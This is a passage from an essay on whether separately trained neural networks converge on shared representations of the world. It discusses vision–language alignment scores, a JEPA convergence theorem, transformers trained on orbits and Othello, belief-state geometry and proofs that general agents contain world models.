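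This restores some support for the original trend, but Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 pairs and counted ten neighbours, so they measured the same coarse agreement. With good captions, separately trained vision and language networks scored just above 0.3, while networks that shared a medium scored about 0.5. Surprisingly, the separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP, a system whose two halves learned together from matching pictures and captions, so a high score doesn't simply reflect how well engineers have joined two networks.

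### What counts as the same scene

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that some networks must converge. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of inputs, such as different photographs of one scene or two people's descriptions of it. It is trained to give both inputs in a pair similar representations, with extra conditions that stop it from representing everything alike.

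In a simple model, the world has a finite number of states, and each state has one picture and one caption that no other state shares. One network learns from pairs of pictures and the other from pairs of captions. If the pairs of pictures link the same states as the pairs of captions, and equally often, the two networks face the same problem in different notation. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, both networks will find it given unlimited data. Their representations will then differ only by a rotation, like two identical maps lying on a table at different angles.

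Like the earlier convergence theorems, this one depends on a match between the learners and the world. In practice, engineers decide which pairs to use. When they pair two descriptions of a scene, the network learns to ignore the choice of words. Two parts of one description share their choice of words, so a network trained on pairs of such parts may keep that information, which no vision network can match. Balestriero and LeCun show that predicting the next word of a text, as most language networks do, amounts to using pairs of this second kind.

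Their experiments support this. A text network trained on pairs of descriptions of the same scene needed 21.6 million samples to score 0.109, while a network trained to predict the next word needed 900 million samples from the same collection to score 0.111. A small network with 109 million adjustable numbers eventually scored 0.184, higher than the 0.154 scored by the best large language model they tested, which had 72 billion.

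The pairs determine which differences a network ignores, roughly as Piaget thought assimilation does for an infant. A constructivist can therefore say that the agreement depends partly on how engineers have divided up experience. A realist can answer that the engineers didn't choose what the network would find after that. Both are right about this theorem, since the best solution depends on which states the pairs link and how often each state occurs.

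### World, data or design?

Some of the similarity between networks exists before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language networks of many sizes using CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so training had made them less alike. The paper concludes that shared design explains much of their similarity, and that language networks represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently.

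This is good evidence that a high score needn't come from learning, but it doesn't show that design explains everything. Untrained networks that receive the same sentences may give similar numbers to sentences that share words. Pictures and captions have no such overlap. Nothing in an untrained network's design links the word "lighthouse" to pictures of tall white towers by the sea, so the agreement between vision and language networks must come mostly from training.

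The world is harder to separate from the training data. People took the photographs and wrote the texts, covering the same things and using the same categories in both. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the agreement between vision and language networks reflects fine distinctions that people also make. People and networks may both have found these distinctions in the world, or networks may have learned them from people. The critics in *The Concept of Representation in ML* add that no correlation between representations can settle what they are about. A pattern that appears whenever a network receives a picture of a lighthouse might stand for lighthouses, or for anything tall and white.

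Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| What they change | If the agreement remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| They leave the networks untrained | It comes from the design or the test inputs | It comes from training |
| They use very different designs | The design doesn't explain it | The shared design produced it |
| They use data that people didn't select or describe | Human categories don't explain it | Human choices produced it |
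| They change the world that generates the data | It doesn't depend on that world's structure | It depends on that structure |

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a reason to vary the test inputs as well, since a representation depends on both the network and its inputs. Researchers can't run the last experiment on the real world, but they can easily run it in a simulated one, where they also know the correct description and can check whether a network has found it.

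### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton found the law of gravity that explains those shapes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also discovers Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in solar systems it hadn't seen.

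They then trained it a little further on a new task, which was to state the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples, because it could work out the rest. But its forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would fit them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which is nonsense. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time.

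The task was partly unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network hardly needs the mass to predict orbits. But distance is easy to calculate from the positions, and three of the five formulas didn't contain it.

If this result is typical, a network can predict accurately without finding the mechanism behind its data, which supports the product claim. However, the network had only one kind of task, and Newton's law is useful when we also want to explain other things, such as tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravity, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise looks for the cause of the failure in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to find first. So the result may be better evidence about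 ordinary transformers than about learning in general.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues repeated their test with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, each recorded only as a list of moves. A network's top prediction for the next move was legal about nine times in ten. The researchers then trained the networks further on small tasks whose answers depended only on the position, to test whether they treated two lists of moves alike when both led to the same board.

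On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating such lists alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves raised this score in the other four kinds of network, but in all five kinds it lowered the score for telling different boards apart.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right. Its picture of the game was a summary suited to its training task. All five designs shared this tendency, so it most likely comes from the training task rather than the design or the game. The summary loses information a good player needs, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later.

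Other researchers have read the position from the internal numbers of similar networks. The two findings are compatible, since a network may contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new. A test of whether a network contains information is therefore easier to pass than a test of how the network uses it.

### Points in a triangle

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Adam Shai and colleagues, reports a test of the easier kind. They trained a transformer on the output of a small random process with hidden states, and checked whether the network had learned to track those states.

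Suppose, for example, that a machine is always in state A, B or C and prints one letter at a time. It prints the letter of its own state 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Before each new letter, it has a 10 per cent chance of moving to another state, chosen at random. Someone who sees only the letters starts with equal probabilities for the three states. If the first letter is A, the probability of state A rises to 80 per cent. If the second letter is also A, that probability rises to about 96 per cent. If the second letter is B instead, it falls to 38 per cent, and state B becomes the most likely at 56 per cent.

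We can draw each set of three probabilities as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. A point close to corner A means A is almost certain. Every series of letters leads to a point, and in the process Shai and colleagues used, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

They then looked in the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They found a two-dimensional projection of these numbers in which the points formed very nearly the same fractal. The network had been trained only to predict the next symbol and had never been shown the hidden states. The match was closer in networks that predicted better.

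These probabilities contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future, much as causal states do. If the result holds generally, networks that learn the same process should come to resemble one another because of the process itself. This supports the realist, but only about the structure of the data. The researchers generated all the data from a tiny, unchanging process, and they knew which shape to look for. In Othello, the number of positions is enormous, and the networks learned something cruder.

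### What an agent's choices reveal

Agents may have to learn more than networks that only predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Their agent receives a goal with up to *n* steps and chooses actions to achieve it. Its permitted failure rate *δ* is relative to the best possible agent, so if *δ* is 0.1 and that agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, theirs must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

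The proof shows how to recover the agent's knowledge from its choices. As a simplified example, suppose we want to know how often a delivery robot slips on a wet floor. We ask it to press one of two buttons and then cross the floor 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if it slips at most 20 times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if it slips more than 20 times. A competent robot will press the left button if it slips on fewer than about a fifth of crossings. We can estimate how often it slips by changing the number 20 until the robot switches buttons.

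If *p* is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *p* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.1, this limit is 0.06 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps and 0.006 for one that can handle 10,001 steps. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at 101 steps is about 0.005, which is five times the probability. A capable agent can therefore be ignorant of rare events, just as the commuter was ignorant of rail strikes.

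The theorem applies regardless of the agent's design or training data, so if its assumptions hold, the common structure comes from the environment. If two agents' estimates for some action are each within 0.06 of the truth, those estimates differ by at most 0.12. Inferring a correct model from success resembles the miracle argument, but here the inference has a proof.

However, the theorem depends on strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states and rules that never change, and the agent must see the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible. Wang would reject at least the first two conditions as a description of what a learner faces. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

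Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Even a far-sighted agent's model can leave out some facts, such as which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses a model when it plans. Like causal states, the model concerns only what the agent can observe, so van Fraassen could accept it.

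The researchers tested a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) sets out to test a separate question that it calls largely unexplored, which is whether large networks that predict the effects of actions also come to resemble one another.

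### As networks grow

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis by Scott Jeen, asks how accurately we could ever simulate the world, and places the platonic representation hypothesis and the big world hypothesis at opposite ends of the range of answers. The question matters to Jeen because he studies agents that learn from recorded data and then must perform new tasks without practice. He says that simulators learned from such data will only ever be approximate, and can be badly wrong about situations the data don't cover.

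If the platonic hypothesis is right, networks should agree about more detail as they get larger, whatever they learn from. The big world hypothesis instead implies that even the largest network must leave out most of the world, and that networks with different data and goals will probably leave out different things. They may agree about broad categories but not about finer details, much as two small maps of a country might both show the motorways but include different footpaths.

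The agreement between vision and language networks so far looks more like the second prediction. This evidence isn't decisive, because Koepke and colleagues mostly compared increasingly large language networks with a fixed vision network, which may have limited the agreement. A better test would enlarge both kinds of network together and compare their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of millions of items. The platonic hypothesis predicts that the score will rise from 0.008 towards the 0.35 or more that networks with the same kind of input already reach. If it stays near 0.008 while both networks keep improving at their own tasks, then networks can describe the world well without sharing a picture of its details.

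Even if the score rose, networks with similar blind spots could come to agree and all be wrong, as the two Bayesians were about the coin that landed heads 60 per cent of the time. To check for this, researchers would have to test what the networks agree on against events unlike anything in their training data.
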